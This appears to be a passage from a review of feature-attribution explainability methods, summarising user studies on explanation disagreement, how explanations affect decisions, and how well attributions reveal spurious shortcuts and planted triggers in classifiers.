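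Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. All but one said that the sizes of the scores were not comparable across methods.

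In a separate survey, 25 people from universities and companies each compared five pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts whether a criminal defendant gets a high risk score. In 68% of answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input only 7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

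Choosing between explanations by intuition favours plausible ones over faithful ones, and could lead someone to reject a correct explanation of a biased model. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, since methods such as the gradient and gradient times input measure different things.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to choose, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, which is 12 of these 14 people, a small sample for a figure that sounds widely applicable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make the choice easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

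### Additive curves and decision trees

Tan and colleagues tested whether people can work with explanations that leave out interactions, using a neural network that predicts demand for rental bikes. The additive explanation was a set of curves, one per feature, which shows more than one score per feature would. With all the features, the curves predicted demand with an error of 0.98. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the error to 0.60, and a large decision tree did equally well.

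The 50 participants were PhD students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course. Each saw one explanation. The table lists 24 people across the first two explanations and 14 across the other two.

| Task | Five curves | Tree, depth 4 | Two curves | Tree, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% |
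| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – |
| Average time (minutes) | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

People who saw the five curves were better at describing the rush-hour peaks in demand, which nobody found in the tree. The smallest tree was much better for calculating a change.

The depth-4 tree was both less accurate than the five curves (an error of 1.16, compared with 1.07) and harder to use, so these results don't show that people do better with a less accurate explanation. Participants never saw the explanations with an error of 0.60, and a tree of depth 6 was already hard to read. The correct ranking of features came from the explanations themselves, so the ranking task tested whether people could read an explanation, not whether they understood the network.

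### Effects on decisions and understanding

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online participants to choose the more accurate of two models that predict Airbnb prices in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Participants saw explanations of both models, and a control group saw random scores. Ridge and lasso are linear models, so their explanations are exact. The table shows how often participants chose correctly.

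| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The random scores contain no information, but people who saw them did better than chance with 27 features. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people picked the model with the smaller displayed error, which is the right choice in six of the ten examples. People did about 9 percentage points better with SHAP than with random scores when there were 27 features, and 3 points better when there were 19. With 27 features, people did worse with the ridge explanations than with random scores, even though the ridge explanations were exact.

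Random explanations can improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which people tried to identify deceptive texts. Highlighting words improved their accuracy whether the words were chosen by LIME or at random.

A more recent study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants judged whether each case was risky after seeing either an explanation from one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. The study found no gain in accuracy from any version, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Standard scores for faithfulness and sparsity (how few features receive most of the credit) poorly predicted which explanations people found clear. If the reviews were split evenly, each of the nine conditions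 had only about 415, so the study could have missed a gain of a few percentage points. Greater confidence without a measurable gain in accuracy is still a risk if it makes analysts less likely to question the model.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct explanations were. They showed 200 people curves with a small peak or valley hidden among random fluctuations. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether it contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked where to look. They shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the right place by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more curves, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

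| Overlap | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but the drop to 70% was clear. Correct heatmaps helped some people much more than others. Of the 51 participants with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 80% right, but many of the others stayed near chance. Eleven of those 23 could not describe the rule. People also judged their own understanding poorly. With 55% overlap, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than guessing.

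The experiment had no group without a heatmap, and real attributions can be wrong in ways other than pointing slightly to one side. Still, it supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that user studies can't replace tests of faithfulness, because people may fail to use a correct explanation and random highlights can help them.

### Finding shortcuts

Attributions are better suited to debugging, where they only have to suggest where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on spurious cues such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands. They scored each attribution's similarity, up to a maximum of 1, to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that hardly responded to the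 tag, which could cause false alarms. With dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). No method reliably revealed a network's reliance on a blurred background.

They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. One of the explanations, TCAV, measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names. The table gives median ratings.

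| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made people more cautious about the flawed model, but only those who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may reveal cues that nobody suspected.

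Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly that the field rewards appealing pictures over useful ones. Researchers sometimes declare a method successful after looking at its maps, or use measures that would not interest an engineer. Casper and coauthors tested 16 methods on networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that controls the output. All but one usually matched the trigger's location less closely than a blank map did. Casper acknowledges that a map can be useful without covering the whole trigger, so this baseline may be too strict. His larger objection is that attributions describe only the inputs one already has, and an engineer might learn as much by checking which test examples the model gets wrong. He mentions one success, in which attributions helped people find inputs that fool a language classifier.

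The strongest reply is that errors alone don't show which part of an input caused them. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to training recordings so that an emotion-recognition model would rely on them. The attributions located the coughs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5. A developer who had never suspected coughs would know which parts of the recordings to listen to.

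When an attribution suggests that a model relies on a feature, removing the feature and measuring the change in accuracy can confirm it. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. When test images contained the square, the gradient's highest value fell in that corner 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM's did 100% of the time. Removing the square reduced the network's accuracy from 98.0% to 63.0%, while a network trained without squares was slightly more accurate on images without them.

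This works best if the images under inspection contain the cue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network misclassified a photograph because of a patch it had seen in training. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch because the photograph didn't contain it. The white square was easier to trace, perhaps because it was always in the same corner. Even on images without the square, Grad-CAM's highest value fell in that corner 92% of the time.

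Developers can also look for patterns across a whole dataset instead of judging maps one by one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into regions, ranks the regions by attribution and compares the rankings for three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute. If the ranking for the model under test resembles the third model's, the model under test may be using that attribute as a shortcut. Nobody has to recognise the cue by eye, but the developer must choose the attribute in advance, so the method can miss unrelated shortcuts.
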